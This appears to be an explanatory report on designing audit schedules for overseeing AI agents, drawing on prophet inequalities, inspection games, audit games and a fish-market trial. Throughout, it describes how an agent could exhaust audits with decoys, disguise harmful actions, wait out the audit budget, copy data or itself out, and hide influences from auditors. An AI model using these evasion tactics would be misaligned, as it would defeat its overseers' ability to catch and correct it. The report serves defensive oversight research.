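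Suppose each of 1,000 actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worth nothing. In most deployments every action is worth nothing, so the median highest value is zero. An overseer who audits the first action worth more than this median will waste the audit if the agent raises its first action to $1. If the overseer instead sets the threshold at half of the average highest value, about $48,000, the agent can use up the audit only by supplying an action worth at least that much. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the overseer then still secures half of what the prophet would have averted at the original values, even if the agent decides on each increase after seeing the earlier values.

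### Daily limits and reserved audits

A company's budget may have more structure than a single total. Suppose its engineer can do at most one audit per day and twenty over the deployment. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a matroid, which is a rule about which sets of audits are allowed. It must have two properties:

- Any part of an allowed set is also allowed.
- If one allowed set is larger than another, the overseer can add some audit from the larger set to the smaller one and still have an allowed set.

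The daily limit passes the second test because the larger set must include an audit on a day when the smaller set has none. A limit on total working time can fail it. An overseer with three mornings available can choose one three-morning audit or two one-morning audits, but can't add either of the short audits to the long one.

A daily limit lowers the best possible guarantee for twenty audits to half of the prophet's total. All the danger might fall on twenty days that each contain a copy of the two-action case that limits a single audit to half, and the daily limit prevents spare audits from other days from being used on those days.

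*Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, November 2026) proves that the overseer can always secure that half. The theorem holds for every matroid, even against an almighty adversary, where the previous guarantee was a quarter. The policy fixes its thresholds in advance and reserves some audits for particular groups of actions.

Their example with three actions shows why the reservations matter. The overseer has two audits. Auditing a migration is worth $12,000 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, and auditing either of two refunds is worth $1,000 for certain. The prophet averts $4,750 on average. If the overseer is willing to audit refunds without restriction, the agent runs both refunds first, and the overseer averts only $2,000, or 42% of the prophet's result. If the overseer instead reserves one audit for the migration,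 that audit averts $3,000 on average and the other averts $1,000 on a refund, for a total of $4,000, or 84%. However, the reserved audit goes unused whenever the migration turns out to be harmless.

To decide what to reserve, the overseer calculates a threshold *t* for every possible group of actions. At this threshold, the group's total expected excess equals *t* times the number of audits that the limits allow within the group. For the migration alone, in thousands of dollars, the equation is

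(12 − *t*)/4 = *t*

which gives *t* = 2.4. No other group has a higher threshold, so the migration gets its own audit with a threshold of $2,400. The overseer then repeats the calculation with the remaining actions and audits. For the two refunds and one audit, the equation is 2(1 − *t*) = *t*, and the threshold is about $667.

The proof extends the argument for a single audit. Each audit the overseer uses in a group averts at least as much harm as the group's threshold, however the agent arranges the group. The overseer also always audits an eligible action that the other eligible actions cannot displace. Whether they can displace it depends only on their values, not on that action's own value. Summed over all groups, these two amounts come to at least half of the prophet's total.

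Hiring more reviewers improves the guarantee. Alon, Gravin and colleagues (2024), in *A Bicriterion Concentration Inequality and Prophet Inequalities for k-Fold Matroid Unions*, consider *k* copies of the same limit, such as *k* reviewers who can each do one audit per day and twenty in total. As a fraction of the prophet's total, the shortfall shrinks to order √(log *k*/*k*), even against an almighty adversary.

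Limits that aren't matroids can be much harder. If we know only that every subset of an allowed set is also allowed, the policy in *Tight Bounds for Downward-Closed Prophet and Secretary Problems* (2026) secures a share of order log log *n*/log *n* against an opponent who adapts the order. That share falls slowly towards zero as the stream gets longer.

Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) prove in *As Easy as Rank One* that an overseer without any forecasts can secure 1/*e* of the best possible total under every matroid if the order is random, which settles a conjecture from 2007. Because the result depends on random order, it does not protect against decoys. They also show that one past example of each action is enough to secure half if the agent fixes the order without seeing the examples or the values. They report that OpenAI has since proved that one example also secures some fixed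 share against an almighty adversary.

### When the agent also controls the values

The guarantees for an almighty adversary require every value to be drawn independently from a distribution the overseer knows. An agent that can influence its own suspicion scores breaks this assumption. It can disguise a harmful action so that the action's apparent value falls below the threshold, or use up the audits with false alarms. The result for raised values doesn't help here, because it assumes the increases are real.

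Values can also depend on each other without deception, as in the earlier example of a plan that might collapse after any step. Immorlica and colleagues show that with arbitrary dependence, no policy can guarantee more than a share of order 1/*n*. Even slight dependence can make a fixed threshold fail. In their example, each action's value includes a small fraction of a far larger value that may come next. That fraction looks just like an ordinary moderate value, so an overseer with a fixed threshold audits too early. The overseer can partly solve this by considering only a random selection of the actions. If each hidden cause affects at most *s* actions, the overseer can secure a share of order 1/*s*.

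If the agent can choose the values freely, no policy does better in the worst case than auditing at random. Suppose each action is worth 1,000 times as much as the one before, until at some point all the values drop to zero. Nearly all the value is in the last action before the drop, and the overseer cannot predict when the drop will come. If the agent picks that point at random, an overseer with twenty audits for 1,000 actions has at most a 2% chance of auditing that last action. Auditing twenty actions at random covers 2% of the total value on average, whatever values the agent picks. Ghuge and colleagues state the general limit that *B* audits of *n* actions can guarantee only a share of order *B*/*n* of the total value.

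For a single audit, the corresponding limit on the chance of auditing the top action is 1/*n*, or 0.1% here (Eberle and Lindermayr, 2026, *The Secretary Problem with a Stochastic Precursor*). The paper also analyzes how much a warning would help if it always came no later than the top action but carried no other information. When actions arrive in random order, a warning at a uniformly random time up to the top action raises the chance of success from 37% to 50%. In the worst order, it raises the chance only from 0.1% to 0.2%. To reach 63%, the warning would typically have to come within about one action of the top one.

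Random auditing works only if the agent can't predict the random choices. An agent that could predict them, like the almighty adversary, would do all its harm through actions it knew the overseer would skip. The overseer should therefore make each random draw after the action arrives. Even then, 2% is a poor result against an agent that does the same harm under any policy, but the risk of an audit might deter an agent that can choose to comply.

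## Inspection games: agents that choose whether and when to violate

Inspection games model an agent that the risk of an audit can deter. The agent knows how many audits the overseer has left but, unlike the almighty adversary, can't predict the overseer's random draws.

### Dresher's game

The first of these games came out of Cold War arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic events that could be secret nuclear tests. Von Stengel (2016) generalizes the game in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Applying the game to AI audits is an inference.

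The overseer has *m* audits left for the remaining *n* periods, which we can think of as flagged actions. In each period, the overseer decides whether to audit and the agent decides whether to violate, without seeing each other's choice. The agent then learns whether the overseer audited. For now, suppose the agent wants to violate only once. If it succeeds, it gains 1 and the overseer loses 1. If an audit catches it, it loses *b*, the overseer gains *b* and the game ends. An audit always detects a violation in the same period but never one from an earlier period.

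Suppose there are two periods and one audit, and *b* is 1. If the overseer always audited the first period, the agent would violate in the second. If the overseer always saved the audit, the agent would violate in the first. So the overseer has to randomise. If *p* is the probability of auditing the first period, an agent that violates immediately gains 1 − 2*p* on average. An agent that waits gains *p* on average, because it can violate safely in the second period if the audit has been used, and has to comply if it hasn't. At *p* = 1/3, both options gain the agent 1/3 on average. At any other *p*, one of them would gain it more than 1/3.

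With more periods, the same choice comes up again and again. Let *v*(*n*, *m*) be the overseer's expected payoff with *n* periods and *m* audits left. The overseer's payoffs in the current period are:

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | *b* |
| Overseer doesn't audit | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

When at least one audit remains, but too few to cover every remaining period, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent were sure to comply, the overseer would save the audit, and the agent would then violate. If the agent were sure to violate, the overseer would audit, and the agent would then comply. Both sides therefore randomise. If there are enough audits for every remaining period, the agent complies and *v* is 0. If no audits remain, the agent violates and *v* is −1.

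Working backwards from these end points gives an exact solution. Define

*s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m* − *i*), for *i* from 0 to *m*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. The overseer should audit the current period with probability

*s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

and the value of the game to the overseer is

*v*(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

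For ten periods and two audits, *s*(10, 2) is *b*² + 10*b* + 45, *s*(9, 1) is *b* + 9, and C(9, 2) is 36. If *b* is 0, the overseer audits the first period with probability 9/45 = 0.20, and the value is −36/45 = −0.80. The overseer is then choosing two periods at random, with every pair equally likely. The agent loses nothing if an audit catches it, so it violates at some point and succeeds 80% of the time.

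If *b* is 1, the probability falls to 10/56 (17.9%) and the value improves to −36/56 = −0.643. The probability then changes with each decision. For the second period, it is 10% if the overseer audits the first and 19.6% otherwise.

The overseer audits less at first when the penalty is higher. The reason is easiest to see with one audit for ten periods. Suppose the agent plans to violate in one of the first nine periods, but violates earlier if it sees the overseer use the audit. It is caught only if the audit comes in the period it picked, so its expected gain is 1 minus (1 + *b*) times the probability of an audit in that period. The overseer must therefore make an audit equally likely in all nine periods, or the agent would pick the period where it is least likely.

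The tenth period is different because, if the audit is still unused by then, the agent knows it is coming and complies. It forgoes the gain of 1 but avoids the penalty *b*. To make waiting as unattractive as violating early, the overseer has to make an audit 1 + *b* times as likely in the tenth period as in each of the others. With *b* = 1, the audit has a probability of 1/11 in each of the first nine periods and 2/11 in the last. The higher the penalty, the more likely the overseer should be to save the audit for the last period.

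### Violations that nobody detected

An overseer who didn't audit a period doesn't know whether the agent violated in it. But if the agent wants to violate only once, the overseer doesn't need to estimate whether it already has. After a successful violation, no later audit can achieve anything, so the overseer loses nothing by acting as if the violation were still to come.

von Stengel proves that the same audit probabilities are also best against an agent that wants to violate several times, however often it has already succeeded. The harm is greater, of course. With ten periods, two audits and *b* = 1, an agent that wants to violate as often as possible gains 2.14 on average instead of 0.643.

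The violations can have different values. In von Stengel's example, someone steals nuclear material bit by bit, and the last theft is the most valuable because it completes a bomb. An AI agent that copied a secret database in parts could be in a similar position. But the result holds only if the penalty is proportional to what the agent would have gained from the violation the audit caught. Von Stengel proves that otherwise the best audit probability depends on how many violations have already succeeded.

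A company that catches its agent copying the database will probably stop using the agent, whether it was copying the first part or the last. The penalty is then large relative to a minor violation but small relative to a major one. The best audit schedule would depend on how much the agent had already copied, which the overseer doesn't know.

The advice to hold audits back also depends on what the agent is tempted to do. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe a firm with twenty truckloads of toxic waste and twenty days to get rid of them. Each day it can pay 0.5 to dispose of one truckload legally or dump it in the river, which costs 1 if an inspector is watching and nothing otherwise. The inspector can watch on only one day, and catching the firm doesn't end the game. The inspector's best policy is to use that inspection on the first day with probability one-half.

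In Dresher's game with twenty periods, one audit and *b* = 1, that probability would be 1/21. The games differ because the firm decides every day whether to dump, and dumping today doesn't affect what it can do tomorrow. The firm therefore gains by dumping on any day when the chance of inspection is below 50%. An AI agent that is tempted to skip a tedious test every day resembles this firm, while one that plans a single act of sabotage is closer to Dresher's violator.

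### Committing to a random schedule

So far, the overseer has gained from catching a violation, but a company would presumably rather its agent complied. Suppose the company loses *a* from a caught violation, 1 from an undetected one, and nothing from compliance. The agent still loses *b* when caught.

If the overseer decides period by period, a higher penalty *b* doesn't help the company. The overseer's audit probability changes with *b*, because it has to leave the agent indifferent between violating and complying. But the agent's probability of violating depends on *a* and not *b*, because it has to leave the overseer indifferent between auditing and not. For ten periods, two audits and *a* = 0.5, von Stengel's formulas give the company an average loss of 0.894 whatever *b* is.

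The same thing happens in a single round. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives an example in which a player who violates gains 2 if there is no inspection and loses 1 if there is. Given the inspector's payoffs in the example, the inspector inspects two-thirds of the time and the other player violates a quarter of the time. If the loss rises from 1 to 4 and the inspector's payoffs stay the same, inspections fall to one-third of the time but violations stay at a quarter. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this finding to the political scientist George Tsebelis.

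The result changes if the inspector can commit to a randomised policy by announcing it in advance, as in Maschler (1966), *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. The other side has promised to comply, so it can't openly announce that it will sometimes violate. In von Stengel's version, the overseer commits to the same audit probabilities as before. These leave the agent indifferent between complying and violating, and raising them very slightly would make complying strictly better, so the agent complies for as long as audits remain. The company's average loss falls from 0.894 to 0.643 if *b* is 1, and to 0.147 if *b* is 10.

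The overseer's commitment to random audits has to be binding. If the agent is sure to comply today, an audit today will find nothing, so an overseer who was free to choose would save the audit for later. An agent that expected the overseer to do this would violate. A company can make the commitment binding by having a program select audits at random and requiring staff to carry them out.

The remaining loss comes entirely from the time after the last audit, when the agent sees that the budget is gone and violates safely. The 0.643 is the probability that the overseer uses both audits before the tenth period. No schedule that the agent can observe does better in this game. With twenty audits for 1,000 flagged actions, the budget runs out early in 96% of deployments if *b* is 1, and in 15% if *b* is 50.

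An obvious precaution is to hide the audits. Suppose the overseer picks two of the ten periods at random and the agent never learns which. Each period then has a 20% chance of an audit however long the agent waits, and violating is worth 0.8 − 0.2*b* on average. The agent complies throughout if *b* is at least 4. (It breaks even at exactly 4, and we assume that it then complies.)

| Penalty *b* | Chance of auditing the first period if the agent sees audits | Agent's average gain if it sees audits | Agent's average gain if it doesn't |
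|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 17.9% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 12.9% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.8% | 0.15 | 0 |

Secrecy adds little when the penalty is low, but a lot when the penalty is moderately high. The company should publish the 20% rate, because the agent has to believe it. Only the draws and the number of audits left need to stay secret.

If the company can't hide its audits, it could set their frequency instead of their number, as von Stengel suggests a treaty could do for inspections. If every flagged action has a 2% chance of an audit until the end of the deployment, the budget never runs out, and the agent always complies if *b* is at least 49. The company would do twenty audits on average, but about one deployment in twenty would need more than 27. The threshold of 49 assumes that reviewers catch every violation they examine. If they catch half, *b* has to be at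 least 99.

A company that can't commit may still deter violations if it has another reason to keep auditing. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an overseer who pays each time it monitors. The risk of violations switches between high and low, and the overseer learns about it only by monitoring. An overseer who monitors only when recent detections justify the immediate cost does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data, because it stops monitoring whenever the risk seems low and then can't tell when the risk rises.

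An overseer who also values the information keeps monitoring at such times. The agents expect this, so they violate less often. Che and colleagues find that this advantage disappears if the agents can see the same record of detections as the overseer, which is another reason to hide audit results from an AI agent. But their model has a large population of agents who each act rarely and don't plan ahead, so it doesn't cover a single agent with a three-month plan.

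### Does the game fit an AI agent?

Everything above depends on *b*, and it's unclear what *b* would be for an AI model. For a tax evader, the penalty is a fine. A company can withdraw a model's permissions, retrain it or stop using it, but these measures deter the model only if they would frustrate one of its aims and it takes that into account when it acts. Otherwise, *b* is 0 and twenty audits for 1,000 flagged actions stop a single violation only 2% of the time.

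The penalty is also small compared with the gain if the agent could escape the company's control by succeeding, for example by copying itself to an outside server. Relative to the gain, the penalty could be much larger for minor sabotage by an agent that wants to keep its access for months. So this kind of deterrence seems most likely to prevent the least serious violations.

The agent gains more if the overseer guesses *b* wrong in either direction. Suppose there are ten periods and two visible audits, and the overseer uses the schedule for *b* = 10 when *b* is really 1. The early audit probabilities are then too low, and the agent gains 0.84 on average by violating at once, instead of the 0.64 it would gain under the correct schedule. If *b* is really 10 and the overseer uses the schedule for *b* = 1, the agent waits for the budget to run out and gains 0.64 instead of 0.15. A constant rate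 with hidden audits is safer, because it doesn't require an estimate of *b*.

The game also assumes that the agent can count audits. A model that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones may be unable to, but it might find reviewers' comments in the project's files or notice that some of its actions took a morning to go through. The company could keep reviewers' notes elsewhere and delay some unaudited actions just as long.

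Models often detect tests, but exploiting an audit schedule would require information about the audit probabilities, the number of audits left and the approximate length of the deployment. A model's current task may contain none of this. An audit of real work also lacks the artificial details that can reveal a test.

The biggest difference between the game and AI oversight is that Dresher's inspector has no suspicion scores, so all periods look alike until the inspector audits one. *The inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1967) addresses the related question of how the game depends on a system of detectors. Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of periods with a random number of suspicious events, which would be closer to a stream of flagged actions.

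Even then, the agent could disguise violations or raise false alarms. Audits of flagged actions don't deter violations that the monitor misses. If false alarms double the number of flagged actions to 2,000, twenty audits cover only 1% of them, and the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 49 to 99 times the gain. An overseer with suspicion scores can audit some types of alert more often than others, but modeling that requires a different game.

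Researchers have begun to combine scores and timing for AI systems. For AI-written code, *Control Tax*, by Terekhov, Liu and colleagues, computes audit strategies that change over a deployment.

### Fish vendors who learned the schedule

The best evidence here on how inspection schedules work in practice comes from Chilean fish markets. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an endangered fish, each September while it reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (*Slippery Fish*, 2022) ran a randomised trial of inspections with the national fisheries agency during the 2015 ban. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

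The vendors worked in 106 groups, each of which rotated between outdoor markets on different days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the groups, 39 on a regular timetable, such as every Tuesday at 10 a.m., and 44 on days that varied from week to week. The researchers also varied how often inspectors came, with 34 groups visited frequently, typically twice a week, and 49 visited once a week. To measure what vendors really sold, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake, in about 900 visits to stalls.

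Hake became less common everywhere during the month. The table shows how much further its availability fell under each schedule than in groups with no intervention. (About half of the inspected groups were also in areas with a campaign asking consumers not to buy hake.)

| Inspection schedule | Extra fall in the share of stalls selling hake |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 19.2 percentage points |
| Predictable | 6.0 percentage points |
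| Once a week | 16.2 percentage points |
| More than once a week | 7.0 percentage points |

Predictable visits had no statistically detectable effect, and the difference between predictable and unpredictable visits was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.036). Less frequent visits appeared to work better than more frequent ones, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.28).

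Part of the explanation is that vendors sold more hake on the days and in the markets that inspectors didn't visit, as Dresher's game would suggest. (The agency chose which of a group's markets to inspect, so this particular comparison wasn't randomised.) Unpredictable visits made this evasion harder and added only about 10% to the cost of the programme.

But vendors also learned how to pass an inspection, which never happens in Dresher's game. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine anyone for it. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks.

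An earlier version of the study, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, compares hiding across the four combinations of timing and frequency. Hidden hake was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any of the other three. The researchers argue that each visit teaches a vendor that inspections are likely, which discourages illegal sales, but also what inspectors fail to check, which makes those sales safer. In their simulations, frequent visits do worse than infrequent ones for a while because vendors learn how to evade inspectors sooner, but do better again in the long run.

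These tricks would also have led an agency that relied on its own inspections to overestimate how well they worked. In groups that had inspections but no consumer campaign, open sales of fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points more than in groups with neither. When the researchers also counted hidden and supposedly frozen hake, the difference shrank to 13.0 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

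The trial is a reason to vary what reviewers check as well as when they check it, and to be wary of any excuse that reviewers routinely accept. The comparison is limited, because fish vendors are not AI agents and a cash fine is a much clearer penalty than anything a company can impose on a model. An agent with no memory between tasks also can't learn from audits the way the vendors learned from visits. But if the company trains the model on audit results, the training could teach it the same lesson, because it would penalise only the violations that reviewers noticed.

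## Randomised audit rates across types of alert

In an audit game, unlike the inspection games above, the overseer commits to a separate probability of auditing each type of alert, such as exports of customer data or tests that the agent skipped. The agent knows these audit rates and either complies or picks the type of violation that suits it best. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

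Blocki, Christin and colleagues developed the model in *Audit Games* (2013) with hospitals in mind, where employees sometimes open patients' records without good reason. Applying it to AI agents is an inference, though two 2026 experiments tested how audits affect language models.

### Two types of alert and forty audits

Suppose the monitor flags 100 data exports and 100 skipped tests over a deployment, nearly all of them harmless, and the company can audit 40 of them. The agent will commit at most one violation. If the violation goes undetected, the agent gains 10 from a harmful export or 4 from skipping a test that would have exposed a fault. An audit always catches a violation, and the agent then loses 10. If the company audits exports at rate *p* and skipped tests at rate *q*, the agent's expected gain is 10 − 20*p* from a harmful export and 4 − 14*q* from a harmful skipped test.

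An overseer who gives all 40 audits to exports, the more suspicious type, reduces the agent's gain from them to 2. But skipping a test is now perfectly safe and worth 4, so the agent does that instead. If the overseer splits the audits equally, exports are worth 6 and the agent chooses them. The agent gains least when both violations are worth the same:

10 − 20*p* = 4 − 14*q*, with 100*p* + 100*q* = 40

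This gives audit rates of about 34% for exports and 6% for skipped tests.

| Audits of exports and skipped tests | Agent's gain from an export | Agent's gain from a skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 and 20 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| About 34 and 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Even the best rates leave the agent a gain of about 3.2, so 40 audits affect which violation it commits but don't deter it. To make both violations worthless, the overseer would have to audit 50% of exports and 29% of skipped tests, which takes 79 audits.

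The benefit of equalised rates depends on the harm each violation does. At those rates the agent is indifferent between the two violations, so the overseer can steer it towards either one by moving a fraction of an audit. If either violation would cost the company $100,000, the overseer should steer the agent towards exports, where an audit catches it 34% of the time. The expected loss is then about $66,000, compared with $100,000 if all 40 audits go to exports and the agent skips a test without risk of being caught. But if a skipped test would cost only $5,000, the overseer should steer the agent towards skipping tests, and auditing only exports does almost as well.

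An agent can hide misbehaviour more easily among types of alert with many false alarms. If there were 1,000 skipped tests instead of 100, the best use of 40 audits would still leave the agent a gain of 3.9, and deterring it would take about 336 audits.

A higher penalty could replace some of the audits. If the penalty for being caught were 27 instead of 10, 40 audits would be just enough to deter the agent. Blocki and colleagues let the overseer choose the penalty as well as the audit rates, but harsher penalties also hurt the overseer more, for example because staff who fear them become less productive. It's unclear how an overseer could nearly triple the penalty for an AI model. A later paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows for several auditors, each qualified to check only some targets.

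*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) argues that ranking alert types by how much damage a violation would do fails against people who weigh the gain from each violation against the chance of an audit. The paper's auditor instead randomises the order of the types and caps the time spent on each. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist, but the paper's approximations clearly beat non-strategic policies on hospital and credit-card data. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) reports a similar advantage for policies trained against an attacker who adapts, in case studies of network intrusion and fraud.

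### Updating the rates and sending warnings

In the example, the overseer knows how many alerts of each type will come. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead recalculates the audit rates whenever an alert arrives, using the remaining budget and a forecast, based on past logs, of how many more alerts of each type will come that day. For each type, the program finds the best audit rates for the auditor among those that would make a violator prefer that type. It then uses the best of these solutions. An alert with a 20% chance of an audit uses 0.2 of an audit from the budget, because the auditor doesn't choose which alerts to audit until the end of the day.

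Yan and colleagues also add warnings. When an employee tries to open a record and sets off an alert, the system may show a warning that the access could be investigated and let the employee choose whether to proceed. A violator who quits at that point is not penalised.

In the two-type example, suppose the overseer audits exports at the 34% rate. The overseer could instead warn the agent about 68% of exports, audit half of those, and audit none of the others. A 50% chance of an audit is just enough to make a warned violator quit. The number of audits and the agent's average gain of 3.2 stay the same, but the chance that a harmful export goes undetected falls from 66% to 32%.

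Warnings help even more when the budget is close to the 79 audits needed for deterrence. With 70 audits and no warnings, the agent still expects a small gain, so it attempts a harmful export, which escapes detection 54% of the time. With warnings, only 7% of attempts succeed.

The drawback is that the overseer no longer catches anyone, because violators quit when warned and nobody audits those who get no warning. Yan and colleagues prove that this is the best policy if, among other conditions, the auditor's loss from missing a violation is sufficiently larger than its gain from catching one. A company that wants to find out whether its agent is trustworthy may value a catch too highly to meet that condition. A violator could also quit after each warning and try again until there is no warning. Yan and colleagues set aside 1% or 5% of the budget to investigate people who try repeatedly.

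The test data were logs from 56 working days at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, covering about 10.75 million accesses to patients' records. These accesses set off more than 26,000 alerts of seven types, for example because an employee and a patient shared a surname or an address. For each of 15 test days, the program estimated future alerts from the previous 41 working days. There were about 460 alerts a day, and the budget was 30, 50 or 70 audits.

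One baseline set all the audit rates at the end of the day. The other recalculated them at each alert but sent no warnings. The two performed almost equally well, so recalculating the rates did little on its own. Warnings made a large difference, as the table shows. Its losses are in points, calculated from the improvements that Yan and colleagues report. An undetected violation loses the hospital between 400 and 2,000 points.

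| Audits per day | Expected loss, recalculated rates only | Expected loss, with warnings | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 381 | 320 | 16% |
| 50 | 351 | 185 | 47% |
| 70 | 327 | 74 | 77% |

With the payoffs that Yan and colleagues used, about 72 audits a day would deter every type of violation. A budget of 70 a day is just short of that, which probably explains why warnings helped so much there, as in the two-type example.

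Warnings also deter honest users. In the hospital's logs, people quit after 18.6% of warnings. The table assumes that the hospital loses one point for each honest user who quits and that the auditor reserves 1% of the budget for repeated attempts. If the loss is ten points and the reserve is 5%, the improvements fall to 3%, 31% and 62%.

All these figures are calculations of how a perfectly rational violator would respond, with payoffs based on an expert's advice. They don't show that the method stopped or caught any real employees. Yan and colleagues also assume only one violator per day.

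Late in the day, as the expected number of further alerts approaches zero, the uncorrected program would use up the rest of the budget, and a violator who waited until then would be safe. Yan and colleagues therefore stop updating the forecast once it falls below a set level, so the program uses the budget more slowly.

Because the audits happen at the end of the day, they can deter or expose a violation but can't stop it. That is enough for an AI agent's reversible actions. For irreversible ones, the overseer could make the random draw as soon as the alert arrives and hold the action if the alert is chosen for audit. Each draw would then use up either a whole audit or none. A warning comes before the action, so it could prevent harm even without an immediate audit, provided the agent believed it and cared about the penalty.

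### Using a cheap check to direct the audits

So far, the overseer has treated all alerts of one type alike. Liu and Shen, in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, add a cheaper and less reliable check before the audit. The check sometimes finds a clue where there is no violation and sometimes misses a violation. They prove that if the decision to audit a target depends only on that target's check, auditing whenever the check finds a clue is an optimal policy for the overseer.

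Suppose a quick check finds a clue in 80% of violations and 10% of harmless actions. To deter the agent in the two-type example, the overseer needs a 50% chance of catching a harmful export and a 29% chance of catching a harmful skipped test. It can achieve this by running quick checks on about 63% of exports and 36% of skipped tests. These 98 checks produce about ten false clues to audit, so the company needs about ten full audits instead of 79. Liu and Shen's simulations of randomly generated games also show large savings, with the checks costing less than the audits they replaced.

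*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives a similar example for providers who are paid to run AI models and might cheat. An honest provider's suspicion score falls to zero, so the provider faces only a baseline audit rate. Auditing more often when there are signs of cheating cuts the required baseline rate in this example from 37% to 14.5%.

Both results require a signal that violators can't fully control. If the agent can remove the clue from a harmful export, the quick check directs audits away from that export. An overseer who uses suspicion scores should therefore base them on evidence the agent can't edit, such as logs from outside its environment.

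### Many agents sharing one budget

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider a large group of agents, such as applicants for benefits, who each report a category and receive more for higher ones. In their setup, the auditor commits to an audit rate for each category, and the agents settle on whichever stable pattern of reports is worst for the auditor. A company could face a similar problem if it ran many copies of an AI model and gave each copy the permissions it said its task required.

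Suppose 1,000 applicants can claim a low, middle or high category, which pay 1, 2 and 3, and being caught in a false claim to the high category costs 4.5. If everyone claims the high category, 222 audits cover only 22.2% of the claims. A false claim is then worth 3 − 0.222 × 4.5 = 2 on average, which is what a middle applicant would get by being honest, so nobody gains by being the first to tell the truth.

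Das and colleagues prove that this outcome is stable under every audit policy if the budget is at most

*n* × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / (penalty for falsely claiming the highest)

where *n* is the number of applicants. With a larger budget, the auditor can rule the outcome out by threatening to spend all the audits on the high category if too many people claim it. A small increase in the budget can therefore change how everyone behaves. But the best policy may still tolerate some false claims.

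They also find that seeing all the reports before setting the rates doesn't help if the auditor pays for each audit and has no fixed budget. This result assumes that no single report noticeably changes the totals and that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

A single audit rate is best when all lies are worth the same. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an agency that approves everyone whose score passes a threshold. To make lying as unattractive as possible, the agency should apply the same audit rate to all approved applicants who could have passed by lying. If it audited one kind of claim less often, liars would switch to that kind. It should skip claims that must be true and always audit those that must be false. Das and colleagues find that uniform auditing is also best in the corresponding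 case of their model.

An AI agent would be in this position if it could avoid review by labelling any action "routine" and gained equally from every false label. Its gains would probably differ, and equal audit rates can then be a poor choice. In the two-type example, the agent gains 6 under equal rates, almost twice the 3.2 it gains under the best rates. These models also assume that auditing a lie always reveals it, and Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work.

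### How audits change what language models disclose

An overseer may want to rely on the agent's own account of which actions need attention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the incentives this creates in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. Five Qwen and DeepSeek models answered 200 questions from each of four benchmarks and rated from 0 to 1 how much each factor in a question, such as a number or a person's gender, had influenced the answer. To audit a rating, the researchers changed that factor three times and measured how often the answer changed. The model lost points based on the squared difference between its rating and this measured frequency.

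If the chance of an audit is proportional to the model's own rating, the model can avoid any loss by rating a factor 0, because that rating is never audited. For a factor that changes the answer half the time, an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points per audit on average, because three trials give a noisy measurement. If the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the rating, a rating of 0 for the same factor loses 0.333 points per audit on average, so the honest rating is better.

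Zhang and colleagues first calculated the ratings that a perfectly rational agent would give. When audits were proportional to the ratings, the agent falsely rated 36.9% of factors at zero and rated the other 63.1% truthfully. The truthful ratings seem to have been for factors that had no influence, so the agent apparently hid every factor that mattered. When audits didn't depend on the ratings, every rating was truthful. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for factors chosen regardless of their ratings made about 98% of ratings truthful.

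The evidence from real models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a menu of possible ratings and described the audit rule. When the menu also showed expected rewards, the models almost always hid their influences under the proportional rule and told the truth under the other rule. But the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so this mainly tested whether they could find the highest number on the menu. When they had to work out the rewards themselves, the audit rule had much less effect. In games with repeated feedback, the proportional rule did lead to more concealment. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence from real models "directional rather than equilibrium evidence" and caution that current models don't consistently exploit an audit rule without explicit guidance.

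If a company's overseer audits the actions that an agent describes as dangerous, the agent may learn to describe its actions blandly. Reserving some audits for actions chosen independently of the agent's descriptions reduces this incentive. These audits can also help measure the monitor's errors.

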